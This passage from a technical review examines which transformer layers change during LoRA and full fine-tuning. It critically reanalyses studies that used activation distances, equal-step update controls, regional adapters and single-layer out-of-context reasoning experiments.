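| 15 | No | 0.24 | 2.59 | 5.6% |
| 20 | No | 0.38 | 4.18 | 4.2% |

The total difference peaks at layer 20, although training changed only the weights in layer 5. About three quarters of the difference at the peak comes from layers that training did not change, but undoing the change in layer 5 would remove all of it. Dividing the difference by the length of the base stream moves the peak to layer 5. CKA and Procrustes distance would show no change at layer 5, because the added vector is the same for every token. In a real model, later layers would respond to the vector differently on different tokens, so these measures would first show a change somewhere above layer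 5.

An activation profile can therefore identify the lowest layer whose changed weights affect the text, but above that layer it can't separate the effect of a layer's own update from the effects of updates in lower layers. When every layer has an adapter, the difference in activations normally begins at the first layer, so the starting point is uninformative too.

Prasanth K measured a large rise of this kind, using adapters on the attention matrices of all 42 layers. At rank 4, the average length of the activation difference grew about 18-fold, from 18 at layer 5 to 321 at layer 38, and at the other ranks it grew 15- to 17-fold. The difference at each layer includes what the lower adapters added and how the layers in between responded, as well as the output of that layer's own adapter, BAx, but the paper treats it as BAx alone. The rise therefore does not show that the late adapters did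 more. Some of it may also reflect growth in the residual stream.

Li and colleagues compared their layer-by-layer profiles with a measure of causal importance. Their models changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers, as measured by linear CKA. They identified the 400 most important internal connections in each tuned model with edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much corrupting a connection would affect the output. These connections clustered in a few layers, which often were not the layers whose attention patterns had changed most.

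Corrupting the 400 selected connections lowered performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for random ones, so the selected connections do matter to the tasks. However, a connection can be essential to the tuned model even if training did not change it. The mismatch therefore shows that the amount of change is a poor guide to what a task needs, but it does not show which changes produced the improvement.

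### Activation changes after supervised fine-tuning

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, applied several of these measures to the same models. Chopra trained four copies of Gemma 3 1B IT, a 26-layer chat model from Google, on one task each: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), school mathematics (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. Tool calling had 50 training examples, and the other tasks had 2,000 each. Training could change every weight, so the study is evidence about full fine-tuning and not directly about LoRA.

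Chopra also subtracted the base model's activations from the tuned model's at each token, centred the differences, and found their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. Each cell in the table below gives the value for layer 7, then the value for layer 22.

| Task | Cosine of raw activations | Cosine of SAE features | Variance on first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 / 0.960 | 0.874 / 0.557 | 78.7% / 32.6% |
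| Tool calling | 0.999 / 0.976 | 0.949 / 0.873 | 74.8% / 17.7% |
| GSM8K | 0.996 / 0.968 | 0.894 / 0.708 | 68.0% / 17.2% |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 / 0.980 | 0.898 / 0.707 | 89.3% / 20.3% |

Chopra concludes that the raw activations barely moved while the SAE features computed from them changed substantially. But a cosine of 0.960 means that two vectors of equal length differ by 28% of that length, which is not a very small change. The SAE subtracts a constant vector and applies thresholds, which could enlarge the difference for many kinds of disturbance. Comparing the results with random disturbances of the same size would show how much of the drop in feature similarity is specific to fine-tuning.

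At layer 7, most of the variation in the change lay along one direction, but at layer 22 it was much more spread out. Chopra infers that early layers make broad, simple shifts and later ones make more complex adjustments. Propagation could also explain the result. The change at layer 22 combines the updates of three times as many layers, along with their responses to one another, so it would probably cover more directions even if each layer's own update were simple.

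To interpret the main directions of change, Chopra found the SAE features most closely aligned with them and had a language model sort the feature descriptions into seven categories. "Collateral", the category for specific or incidental concepts unrelated to the task, was the largest at layer 22 on all four tasks. It included 7 of 10 aligned features for GSM8K, 6 of 10 for MultiNLI, 6 of 11 for tool calling and 5 of 10 for WildJailbreak.

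The paper states that the same holds at layer 7, but its counts are less clear. "Collateral" had the highest count only for GSM8K, tied with formatting features on two tasks, and came behind reasoning features on WildJailbreak. The language model's instructions also made "Collateral" the default for any feature that seemed unrelated to an assistant's abilities. Without knowing what share of all features would fall into this category, we can't tell whether the main direction of change favours incidental features or just reflects how common they are in the dictionary.

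Chopra's claim that safety training is concentrated in early layers is weaker still. It rests on 30 features switching on or off at layer 7, compared with 10 at layer 22. But the method selected the ten most frequently switched features for each unusually disruptive direction, and there were three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The 3-to-1 ratio therefore reflects the number of directions rather than the total amount of feature change. By both cosine measures, the safety-trained model changed more at layer 22 than at layer 7, as did the other three models.

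### Earlier evidence from LISA and BERT

In *LISA*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B on instruction data, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and averaged each layer's weight norm over the training steps. With LoRA, the norm of the input embedding or the output matrix was often hundreds of times larger than those of the layers between them. Full fine-tuning showed no such marked difference. Based on this result, they developed a training method that always updates the embedding and output matrices and updates only a few randomly selected middle layers at a time.

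The *LISA* formula averages ‖θ‖, the size of the weights, not the size of their change. A layer with large starting weights can score high even if training hardly moves it. *NormTune* did sum weight changes, and found only the sixfold range between layers described earlier. The two results are not directly comparable, because the extreme values in *LISA* were in the embedding or output matrix. Still, the *LISA* norms are poor evidence that LoRA learns hundreds of times more in one place than in another. Later work has mostly built on the observed skew. *Outlier-weighed Layerwise Sampling for LLM Fine-tuning* (2024), for example, takes it as background for another method of sampling layers.

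Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, found that full fine-tuning of BERT, a 12-layer language model, changed activations most in the layers nearest the output and very little in those nearest the input. They took 5,000 tokens, computed the cosine similarity of every pair within the original model and within the fine-tuned one, and correlated the two sets of similarities at each layer.

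The depth of the change varied with the task. After training on MultiNLI, the second-to-last layer still had a similarity of 0.84 to the base model. A model trained to answer questions about a passage stayed close to the base model up to layer 7 and then diverged sharply. A model trained to parse grammar began to diverge at layers 4 and 5. The MultiNLI and question-answering models differed more from the base model on text like their training data than on Wikipedia sentences.

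*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) confirmed that lower layers change less. It also found that higher layers do not change arbitrarily, as their geometry kept a correlation above 0.5 with the original. *L2-LoRA* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) used a late shift in causal importance to justify restraining LoRA updates more strongly in lower layers.

Merchant and colleagues suggested that the overall trend might come from optimisation, with gradients shrinking as they pass down from the loss. This explanation is more plausible for BERT than for the Qwen and Llama models discussed earlier, because BERT normalises the residual stream after each addition, so the error signal does not pass down unchanged. The differences between tasks suggest that gradient decay is not the whole explanation, although the parsing model also differed in its output module and training schedule. Billa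 later tested the suggestion more directly by making every layer's relative update the same size.

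## Equalising update size across layers

If late layers change most because training moves their weights further, then making the weight updates the same size in every layer should remove the pattern. Billa tested this only on full fine-tuning. He also measured LoRA, but without equalising the updates.

### Models, objectives and training conditions

Billa trained 15 models in 240 runs. Of these runs, 226 used nine small models with 110 to 350 million parameters, and 14 used six larger OPT and Pythia models with 1.3 to 6.9 billion. Of the small models, BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-base are encoders, which read a whole text at once. OPT-125m, GPT-2 medium, Pythia-160m and CodeGen-350M are decoders, which predict each token from the ones before it. Mamba-130m and RWKV-4-169m are not transformers and carry information along the text in a running state.

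All the training text came from Wikipedia, and only the training objective varied. None of the runs taught a behaviour such as refusing requests or giving bad advice. Some objectives were the same as those used in pre-training or close to them: masked language modelling (predicting hidden words) for the encoders, causal language modelling (predicting the next token) for the decoders, and span denoising (restoring missing stretches of text). The BERT models also learned to judge whether one sentence follows another.

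The last two objectives, SimCSE and Barlow Twins, train a model to produce one useful vector per sentence. SimCSE runs each sentence through the model twice with different random units switched off, then pulls the two resulting vectors together and pushes them away from those of other sentences. Barlow Twins also compares two versions of each sentence, but it trains each dimension of the vector to agree across the versions and to be uncorrelated with the other dimensions. Billa calls both objectives contrastive. In the decoders, both use only the last token's vector.

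Each of the 38 pairings of a small model with an objective went through five ordinary training conditions:

- standard, using AdamW with a learning rate that falls by 5% per layer from top to bottom;
- uniform, with the same learning rate in every layer;
- LoRA, with rank-8 adapters in every layer;
- frozen normalisation parameters;
- a frozen bottom half of the layers.

That makes 190 runs. Another 20 used the equal-step control, on five of the transformers, and 16 repeated the standard condition with other seeds.

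To measure change, Billa ran 290 fixed texts through each model before and after training. He computed the Procrustes distance and linear CKA at seven depths, from 10% to 100% of the way through the layers, and fitted a straight line to each set of seven values. A positive slope means that layers nearer the output changed more. The slopes below use Procrustes distance.

### Profiles under ordinary training

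The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 runs. The exception was CodeGen trained on Barlow Twins with frozen normalisation, at −0.03.

Two of the five conditions favour late change by design. The standard condition uses a lower learning rate for lower layers, so the bottom layer trains at 57% of the top layer's rate in a 12-layer model and 31% in a 24-layer model. Another condition freezes the bottom half of the model, which leaves the lower layers little room to change. But the slope was still positive in 113 of the 114 runs with neither feature.

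The objective affected how steep the slope was. Before training, Billa measured how differently each new objective and the pre-training objective would push the final layer's activations. In eight of the nine small models, a larger difference tended to go with a steeper slope. This is weak evidence, because each model had only four or five objectives and the difference for the pre-training objective was zero by definition. BERT-base's steepest slopes came from judging sentence order. Its pre-trained output module answered "next" for 88% of the pairs, although only half were consecutive, so most examples pushed the model in the same direction. Billa measured far more consistent gradients for this objective than for masked language modelling.

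Architecture seemed to determine how far the change spread across layers. By linear CKA, the last of the seven depths accounted for 98% to 100% of the total change in GPT-2 and OPT, compared with 47% in Pythia and 41% in BERT-base. The OPT figure depends heavily on the measure, since the last depth accounted for only 56% of the total Procrustes distance in OPT's standard run on causal language modelling. CKA gives heavy weight to dimensions with very large values, which may have hidden changes in OPT's lower layers.

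### How the equal-step control works

The control adjusts the weights after every optimiser step. It saves a copy of the weights, lets AdamW take its usual step, and then rescales each layer's change so that its norm is exactly 0.001 of the norm of that layer's saved weights:

W_new = W_old + 0.001 × (‖W_old‖ / ‖ΔW‖) × ΔW

Suppose two layers both have a weight norm of 50, and AdamW moves one by 0.02 and the other by 0.2. The control moves both by 0.05, so it multiplies the first change by 2.5 and the second by 0.25. The direction of each change stays the same. All the weights in a layer share one factor, so a layer's attention weights can still change more than its MLP weights. The embeddings and other parameters outside the layers form another group.

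The same ratio appears in LARS and LAMB, two optimisers for training with very large batches. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimisers, describes the aim as preventing layers with unusually large gradients from taking disproportionately large steps. AdamW already evens out much of the difference in gradient size, so the control mainly removes differences due to gradient consistency, original weight size and learning rate.

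### Which slopes survived

Billa compared sequential and parallel transformer layers, which he calls blocks. In a sequential block, attention adds its output to the residual stream, and the MLP then reads the updated stream. In a parallel block, attention and the MLP read the same input and the block adds both outputs at the end, so the MLP cannot use what attention computes in that layer. BERT, OPT and GPT-2 have sequential blocks, while Pythia and CodeGen have parallel ones.

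The table gives slopes for language modelling (masked in BERT, causal in the others) and SimCSE. Billa reports the standard and equal-step slopes, but the uniform-rate and LoRA slopes come from fitting the same kind of line to the distances in his appendices.

| Model | Objective | Standard | Uniform rate | LoRA | Equal-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Language modelling | 0.265 | 0.257 | 0.254 | 0.238 |
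| BERT-base | SimCSE | 0.546 | 0.536 | 0.520 | 0.668 |
| OPT-125m | Language modelling | 0.208 | 0.223 | 0.157 | 0.296 |
| OPT-125m | SimCSE | 0.332 | 0.312 | 0.248 | −0.233 |
| GPT-2 medium | Language modelling | 0.513 | 0.523 | 0.355 | 0.605 |
| GPT-2 medium | SimCSE | 0.849 | 0.809 | 0.897 | −0.006 |
| Pythia-160m | Language modelling | 0.131 | 0.126 | 0.132 | 0.000 |
| Pythia-160m | SimCSE | 0.418 | 0.365 | 0.359 | −0.106 |
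| CodeGen-350M | Language modelling | 0.272 | 0.267 | 0.243 | 0.160 |
| CodeGen-350M | SimCSE | 0.397 | 0.154 | 0.485 | −0.146 |
| OPT-1.3B | Language modelling | 0.219 | not run | not run | 0.099 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Language modelling | 0.174 | not run | not run | 0.265 |

The standard and equal-step runs in each row differ in more than the rescaling, although Billa writes that this is the only difference. The equal-step runs used a uniform learning rate, while the standard runs lowered it layer by layer. BERT also trained for three passes through the data under the standard condition but only one under equal-step. The learning-rate difference matters little for most of the results. Switching from the standard condition to a uniform rate changed the slope by less than 0.06 in 18 of the 20 pairings that had an equal-step run on a small model. The exceptions were CodeGen's two contrastive objectives.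 For one of them, SimCSE, the switch lowered the slope from 0.397 to 0.154 before any equalising.

In the small models, the slope survived in 10 of 12 pairings with sequential blocks and 2 of 8 with parallel blocks. Billa also groups the four decoders by objective, counting 7 of 8 survivors for causal language modelling and span denoising but only 2 of 8 for the contrastive objectives. Pythia's slope of +0.018 for span denoising counts as a survivor in the grouping by objective but not in the grouping by block type. Counting it as a survivor in both would give 3 of 8 for parallel blocks, while counting it as a collapse in both would give 6 of 8 for causal language modelling and span denoising. The slope is probably indistinguishable from zero, since the same pairing had a standard deviation of 0.025 across three seeds under standard training, and the equal-step run used only one seed.

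The contrast between block types reversed in larger models. OPT's equal-step slope for causal language modelling fell from 0.296 at 125 million parameters to 0.099 at 1.3 billion, while Pythia's rose from zero at 160 million to 0.265 at 1.4 billion. In his main text, Billa describes this as a narrowing gap and gives the small-model gap as 0.165, but the gap calculated from his slopes is 0.296 at the small size and 0.166 in the opposite direction at the larger size.

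With one run per model and two sizes per family, it is hard to say why. OPT and Pythia differ in pre-training data and tokenisation, so even the contrast between the small models may not come from block type. Billa acknowledges that a causal claim would need models that differ only in block type. The larger models' standard runs also used batches of 8, while their equal-step runs used an effective batch of 32, so comparing those two columns does not isolate the effect of the control. The comparison across model sizes avoids that problem because Billa matched the batch size and number of steps in the equal-step runs.

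### Steeper slopes and larger changes

Billa interprets the steeper slopes in OPT and GPT-2 as a sign that ordinary training partly hides a depth structure in those models. However, equal-step training also changed the models much more overall. He chose the ratio of 0.001 to roughly match the total change in activations from standard training, but in the language-modelling runs on the five small models, the average distance across the seven depths was about two to five times as large as with standard training.

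When every distance grows, the slope tends to grow too, even if the pattern stays the same. Dividing each slope by the average distance corrects for this. The corrected slope falls from 2.9 under standard training to 1.6 under equal-step for OPT, from 2.8 to 1.7 for GPT-2, from 1.5 to 0.6 for BERT and from 1.1 to 0.3 for CodeGen. Relative to the total amount of change, equalising the updates flattened the language-modelling profile in all five small models, including those where it held steady or got steeper by Billa's own ratios.

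This supports a partial optimisation effect more consistently than the raw slopes do. It isn't conclusive, because Procrustes distance has a maximum, and large changes can flatten a profile by approaching it. An equal-step run would separate these two explanations if it used a smaller ratio, chosen so that its average distance matched that of the standard run.

### Profiles that a straight line does not fit

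In Pythia, the distances at the seven depths show that change rose and then fell with depth, which left the slope near zero. Equal change at all depths would also give a slope near zero.

| Pythia-160m run | 10% | 25% | 40% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, standard | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.088 | 0.094 | 0.124 | 0.160 | 0.278 |
| Language modelling, LoRA | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.051 | 0.076 | 0.203 |
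| Language modelling, equal-step | 0.373 | 0.805 | 0.956 | 0.881 | 0.767 | 0.702 | 0.479 |
| SimCSE, standard | 0.132 | 0.979 | 1.18 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.14 | 0.571 |
| SimCSE, LoRA | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.047 | 0.068 | 0.115 | 0.478 |
| SimCSE, equal-step | 1.16 | 1.20 | 1.12 | 1.14 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

Under equal-step language modelling, Pythia changed most at 40% depth, where the change was twice as large as at the output. The control therefore moved the peak to the middle of this model but did not remove the depth pattern. A straight line fitted across all depths has a slope of zero, which hides the pattern, and leaving out the last depth would change the slope to +0.246.

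The slope describes the standard SimCSE run just as poorly. At 0.418, it counts as change increasing toward the output, and Billa describes the profiles behind the 189 positive slopes as rising steadily or nearly so. In this run, however, the change peaked at 40% depth and fell to half that level at the output. The slope is positive mainly because the lowest layers changed so little.

With equal-sized steps, the language-modelling slope looks more robust in OPT-125m than in GPT-2. OPT-125m's slope is still 0.223 when the last depth is left out. In GPT-2, most of the slope comes from the jump at the last depth, and leaving that depth out reduces the slope from 0.605 to about 0.11. Some of that jump could come from GPT-2's final normalisation step, if the last measurement was taken after it.

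### Noise in layers with little gradient

The contrastive objectives produce almost no gradient in the decoders' early layers. Billa suggests that the control scales up these tiny updates to match those in other layers, so the early layers receive mostly noise.

Equal-sized steps could move a layer far from its starting weights even if it received no useful signal. The small equal-step runs on causal language modelling took 15,625 steps, each 0.001 of a layer's weight norm. As a rough estimate, if each step pointed in an unrelated random direction, the layer would end up about √15,625 = 125 step lengths from where it began, or 12.5% of its weight norm. Adam's momentum makes neighbouring steps more alike, so the real drift would probably be larger. For comparison, *RSRA* uses about 1% as a rough size for an entire trained LoRA update.

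The slope disappeared because training had heavily altered the activations at every depth, including those it normally leaves almost untouched. The Procrustes distances fit this explanation. In GPT-2 trained on SimCSE, the distance at 25% depth was 0.033 under standard training and 1.02 under equal-step training, and all seven equal-step distances were between 0.97 and 1.13. The practical limit on the distance is below √2 here because there are fewer texts (290) than hidden dimensions in the model, so a rotation can partly align even unrelated activations.

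The collapsed contrastive slopes are therefore weak evidence that the original pattern was only an effect of update size. A contrastive slope that remains after update sizes are equalised can be just as uninformative. BERT's equal-step slope for SimCSE was 0.668, but six of its seven distances were between 1.02 and 1.26, and the slope came mostly from the lower distance at the first depth.

### Equal weight change and equal effect

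The control equalises how far the weights move, but moves of the same size can have very different effects on the model's predictions. Sehanobish and Lovering found that random entries of B can move about as far as carefully selected ones while barely affecting the predictions. Billa notes that a control weighted by Fisher information, which estimates how strongly each weight affects the predictions, would equalise the effect instead, but would require much more computation.

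Equalising update size also does not stop changes from accumulating through successive layers. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) avoids this in its theoretical analysis by assuming that only one LoRA layer trains, so that layer's input stays fixed. In an equal-step run, every layer trains, so the distance from the base model could grow toward the output even if all layers were equally suited to the new objective.

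A slope that remains after equalising update sizes could reflect learned structure but doesn't establish it. A useful comparison would be a run whose updates had the same size in every layer but random directions. If its profile had the same slope, the rise would come from how the model passes changes to higher layers, whatever it was learning. The slope would still reflect a property of the base model, but it wouldn't show where the model had stored anything relevant to the objective.

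### LoRA under the same test

All 38 LoRA runs on the small models had a positive slope. So did the eight runs on models above 1.4 billion parameters, for which Billa used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning to save memory. Model size made little difference to the slope. For causal language modelling, the slopes in OPT were 0.157 at 125 million parameters, 0.179 at 2.7 billion and 0.197 at 6.7 billion. In Pythia they were 0.132 at 160 million, 0.150 at 2.8 billion and 0.147 at 6.9 billion.

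Two training methods can have similar slopes but quite different profiles across layers. For Pythia-160m on SimCSE, the slope was 0.418 with full fine-tuning and 0.359 with LoRA. But at 40% depth, full fine-tuning had changed the activations by 1.18 and LoRA by only 0.015. Almost all of LoRA's change was at the output, while full fine-tuning had altered most of the layers.

On language modelling, LoRA also concentrated change nearer the output. In all five models, its slope, divided by the average distance, was steeper than that of full fine-tuning at a uniform rate. The difference was large in Pythia (2.0 compared with 0.8) and small in GPT-2 (2.7 compared with 2.5).

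The low-rank update may not be the reason. Full fine-tuning could also change the token embeddings, which these LoRA runs left frozen. In BERT's masked-language-modelling run with the bottom half frozen, the first measured depth changed by 0.058, compared with 0.088 when all layers and embeddings were trained. No layer at or below that depth was trainable, so this change must have come from the embeddings. The OPT runs placed adapters only in attention, which also left the MLPs frozen. Billa used the same learning rate in every condition without matching how much each run learned, so LoRA may have had less effect overall.

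No run combined LoRA with the equal-step control, and the control would need redesigning first. It sets each step to a fraction of the current weight norm. B starts at zero, so if it had its own group, its step would be zero and it would never move. Grouping A and B together would avoid this but make the step size arbitrary. *PoLoRA* (2026) points out that multiplying A by a constant and dividing B by the same constant leaves BA unchanged. But this changes the combined norm of A and B, so the control would set different step sizes for the same BA. With the new LoRA optimiser presented in that paper, the norms of A and B settled at a ratio near 1 in Llama-3.2-1B, but Adam might not keep them balanced.

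A better LoRA version would fix the change in the product at each step, relative to the frozen matrix:

‖s(B_new A_new − B_old A_old)‖ = τ‖W₀‖

If an AdamW step would change A and B by dA and dB, multiplying both changes by a factor c changes the scaled product sBA by s[c(dB·A + B·dA) + c²dB·dA]. For small steps the last term is negligible, so c is easy to find and the direction of the update stays nearly the same. The ratio τ would have to be far below Billa's 0.001, because ten steps of that size in the same direction would move the weights by 1%, which is roughly the size of a whole trained update.

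The closest LoRA experiment, which had a different purpose, is *NormTune*, in which Li and colleagues raised the learning rate only in layers whose weights had moved little. At rank 256, this increased average accuracy on their reasoning benchmarks from 55.2% to 68.6%, while raising the rate tenfold in every layer reduced it to 49.7%. Faster training overall is therefore less likely to explain the gain, although a smaller uniform increase might have helped. Even a simple schedule that raised the rate in every layer below layer 45 reached 63.2%.

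Li and colleagues measured weight changes and accuracy, so their results do not show whether the activations still changed most near the output. Billa's objectives did not include instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback. For a behaviour such as harmful medical advice, an equal-step test would also have to measure how often the model gave bad advice, and stop each run when it reached the same rate.

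## Training adapters in only one part of the model

Another way to test location is to put adapters in a single layer or region, freeze everything else, and see whether the model still learns the behaviour. If it does, changing that part alone is enough to produce it.

If adapters in one part of the model are enough to produce a change, the change may still appear elsewhere when every layer has an adapter. When all layers train together, the gradients for some layers shrink as others reduce the shared error. A layer trained alone has to produce the whole effect, including any part that other layers would have supplied. It may also rely on the frozen layers above it to turn its output into the new behaviour.

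### Five kinds of learning in Llama-3.1-8B

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, used this design to compare five kinds of learning. They invented 25 items of each kind for the model to learn:

- word meanings, such as "daxel" for a bird;
- facts, such as the capital of an imaginary country;
- behavioural policies, such as asking for the recipient when a request for an email doesn't name one;
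- causal rules, such as a valve that lowers the temperature when it opens;
- procedures, such as a device that is ready only after setup, activation and verification.

The researchers attached rank-8 adapters to all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, or to only eight layers, either early, middle or late. Each item had 8 or 10 training examples and 22 test questions. The test questions gave three measures. Acquisition is accuracy on new and reworded questions about the item, such as what a daxel is. Transfer is accuracy when the item appears in a new context, such as a sentence about a daxel building a nest. Boundedness is accuracy on similar-looking questions where the item should not apply, such as whether a daxel is a chair.

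Each cell below gives acquisition, transfer and boundedness in percent, averaged over three seeds.

| Kind of learning | All layers | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word meanings | 99.7 / 84.9 / 39.7 | 97.2 / 40.6 / 68.0 | 86.4 / 50.7 / 44.2 | 76.3 / 55.0 / 33.7 |
| Facts | 89.6 / 82.0 / 33.3 | 32.4 / 20.4 / 37.6 | 38.0 / 35.3 / 46.9 | 52.1 / 63.1 / 57.1 |
| Behavioural policies | 94.0 / 94.2 / 89.6 | 84.1 / 88.2 / 73.1 | 88.0 / 90.4 / 85.8 | 93.1 / 87.6 / 64.2 |
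| Causal rules | 100.0 / 80.2 / 50.0 | 93.5 / 55.1 / 28.4 | 98.5 / 68.0 / 50.0 | 96.3 / 58.7 / 44.7 |
| Procedures | 82.7 / 68.7 / 75.1 | 74.9 / 33.8 / 44.0 | 75.6 / 62.4 / 76.4 | 60.0 / 58.7 / 82.0 |

Training adapters only in the early layers was almost enough to acquire word meanings, with 97.2% acquisition compared with 99.7% when training all layers. It scored 28.3 points higher than all-layer training on boundedness but 44.3 points lower on transfer. For facts, training late layers worked better than training early ones, by 19.7 points on acquisition and 42.7 on transfer. But late layers still reached only 52.1% acquisition, so none of the three regions was sufficient for facts.

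For behavioural policies, training only the late layers scored 5.1 points higher than training only the middle layers on acquiring the action, but 21.6 points lower on withholding it when it did not apply. Training the middle layers gave the best transfer of any single region for causal rules and procedures. Training all layers gave the highest acquisition and transfer for all five kinds of learning.

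Boundedness is harder to interpret. Before training, the model scored 100.0% on it for word meanings and 99.3% for facts, because a model can't overapply something it has not learned. Training adapters in only the late layers gave a higher score on facts than training them in all layers (57.1% compared with 33.3%), but some of that difference may reflect weaker learning.

That explanation doesn't fit the early layers, which learned nearly all the word meanings. But an adapter that made the model more likely to answer "no" would do better on boundedness and worse on some of the yes/no questions in the transfer test, as happened with the early layers. Ramnauth and Scassellati found few default answers of this kind in the policy, causal and procedural tasks, but they did not check for them in word meanings or facts.

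### Adapter size, repeated runs and the learning rate

The all-layer adapters had about four times as many parameters as the regional ones. Ramnauth and Scassellati ran two controls to remove this difference. One raised the rank of the regional adapters to 32, and the other lowered the rank of the all-layer adapters to 2. Each control also included runs with the same rank and number of layers as the main experiment, so readers can check how closely the original scores were reproduced. The table gives the results for word meanings in percent.

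| Layers and rank | Experiment | Acquisition | Transfer | Boundedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, rank 8 | Main | 97.2 | 40.6 | 68.0 |
| Early, rank 8 | Control | 97.5 | 64.2 | 46.4 |
| Early, rank 32 | Control | 94.4 | 51.1 | 58.7 |
| All, rank 8 | Main | 99.7 | 84.9 | 39.7 |
| All, rank 8 | Control | 100.0 | 76.4 | 43.3 |
| All, rank 2 | Control | 99.9 | 52.9 | 51.1 |

Acquisition barely changed between runs and remained much higher for early layers than for the other regions. The trade-off between transfer and boundedness was much less stable. With early adapters at rank 8, transfer rose from 40.6% to 64.2% and boundedness fell from 68.0% to 46.4%. The main result, that early adapters transfer worse and are more bounded than all-layer adapters, held in only one of the two comparisons at equal size. It held when early adapters at rank 32 were compared with all-layer adapters at rank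 8, but reversed when early adapters at rank 8 were compared with all-layer adapters at rank 2.

The reported confidence intervals do not reflect this instability. The 95% interval for the 28.3-point advantage in boundedness runs from 25.0 to 30.7, but it comes from resampling three seeds, so it can't extend beyond the range of the differences for those seeds. The rank-8 scores from the controls would give an advantage of only 3.1 points.

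The result for facts is much firmer. Late layers beat early ones on transfer by 43.5 points in one control and 48.7 in the other. But spreading a small adapter across the whole model worked far better than concentrating it in the late layers, the best region. With equal parameter counts, all-layer adapters at rank 2 acquired 87.2% of the facts, while late adapters at rank 8 acquired only 50.9%. Raising the rank of the late adapters to 32 did not help, and they acquired 50.1%.

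Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports a similar effect when LoRA is restricted to certain types of matrix. LoRA on the attention matrices alone did worse than LoRA on all matrices, even when the attention adapters had a higher rank to match the parameter count.

The learning rate may explain the regional shortfall. Ramnauth and Scassellati do not state the one they used or describe tuning it for each region, and they chose the number of training examples by testing all-layer LoRA. At the same learning rate, training eight layers usually reduces the loss more slowly than training 32. If each layer contributed equally, the regional runs would start with a quarter of the all-layer run's reduction per step. Training may have ended before some of them learned as much as they could, so 52.1% is not necessarily the limit of what late layers can learn about facts.

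Early layers were the best region for acquiring word meanings and the worst for acquiring facts. This reversal is the study's best evidence for learned structure, because a region that learned faster in general would have an advantage on every task. An untuned learning rate could create such an advantage, since a region with larger gradients would learn faster. The evidence would be stronger if the learning rate were tuned for each region and task, because gradient sizes also depend on the training data.

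### Other models

The researchers repeated the main comparisons in four more models, with the same number of training examples per item as for Llama. The table gives the advantage, in percentage points, of the region they expected to do better.

| Comparison | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word meanings: early over late, acquisition | 20.8 | 17.9 | 12.9 | 5.2 | −47.7 |
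| Facts: late over early, transfer | 48.7 | 39.8 | 7.8 | 63.3 | 37.8 |
| Policies: middle over late, boundedness | 23.3 | 25.1 | 10.0 | 16.4 | 11.8 |
| Causal rules: middle over early, transfer | 2.7 | 16.2 | 0.0 | 7.1 | 11.1 |
| Procedures: middle over early, transfer | 19.1 | 24.2 | 1.3 | 32.4 | 21.8 |

Training adapters in late layers works better for teaching facts in every model. The advantage of early layers for teaching word meanings replicates in four of the five models, but Qwen shows such a strong reverse effect that the average advantage across all five is only 1.8 points.

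The model explained more of the variation in the regional profiles (34.2%) than the kind of learning did (25.0%). Some of the variation between models may come from undertraining. With the number of examples chosen for Llama, all-layer training in Gemma reached only 51.2% acquisition on causal rules, compared with 92.7% with more examples.

Training a single layer can also be enough in one type of model but not in another. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a preference from a teacher's outputs, even though those outputs seem unrelated to the preference. Earlier work on language models found that training only the first layer was enough for this to happen. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which also takes images. Training all the language layers increased the student's preference for pandas, but training only the first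 language layer lowered it by 2.58 points. The test covered only one preference in one model.

### Out-of-context reasoning from one layer

In out-of-context reasoning, a model uses what it learned in fine-tuning to answer questions unlike the training examples. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studied this in Gemma 3 12B. In one task, the model learned to always choose the risky option, or always the safe one, and then had to describe its attitude to risk. In another, it learned to predict the outputs of a function with a random name, and then had to say what the function was. In a third, it learned distances and directions between a codenamed city and other cities, and then had to identify the city.

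The researchers put rank-64 adapters on the MLPs, either in every layer or in one layer at a time. The best single layer was 22 for the risk task, 2 for the function 3x + 2, and 15 for the city of Tokyo. On the risk task, single-layer adapters at around layers 20 to 30 did as well as all-layer LoRA. On the function and city tasks, all-layer LoRA failed almost all the test questions, but single-layer adapters succeeded on the function across a range of early and middle layers and had some success on Tokyo at layers 14 to 16.

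The function result shows that the layer where an adapter is enough to produce a behaviour can differ from where ordinary training makes the change. All-layer LoRA could have reached the same solution as the layer-2 adapter by leaving every other adapter at zero, but ordinary training found a different solution. Wang and colleagues suggest that single-layer adapters do well because they avoid overfitting. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because the all-layer runs adapted three MLP matrices per layer and the single-layer runs adapted only one. An all-layer run with a much lower rank or less training would help show whether overfitting was the problem.

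To find out what the single-layer adapters had learned, the researchers collected the vectors an adapter added at 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The absolute cosine similarity between almost any two of these vectors was close to 1. The adapters therefore used essentially one direction, though a rank-64 adapter can use up to 64 independent ones. This makes them much like a steering vector whose strength can vary.

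The researchers then extracted that direction and added it to the base model as a fixed vector. On the function task, the vector matched the adapter in early layers, but its results varied more and generalised less well. For the model trained to choose safe options, the words closest to the vector at layer 22 included "cautious" and words for lowering or reducing in several languages. The vectors for the other tasks had no obvious meaning.

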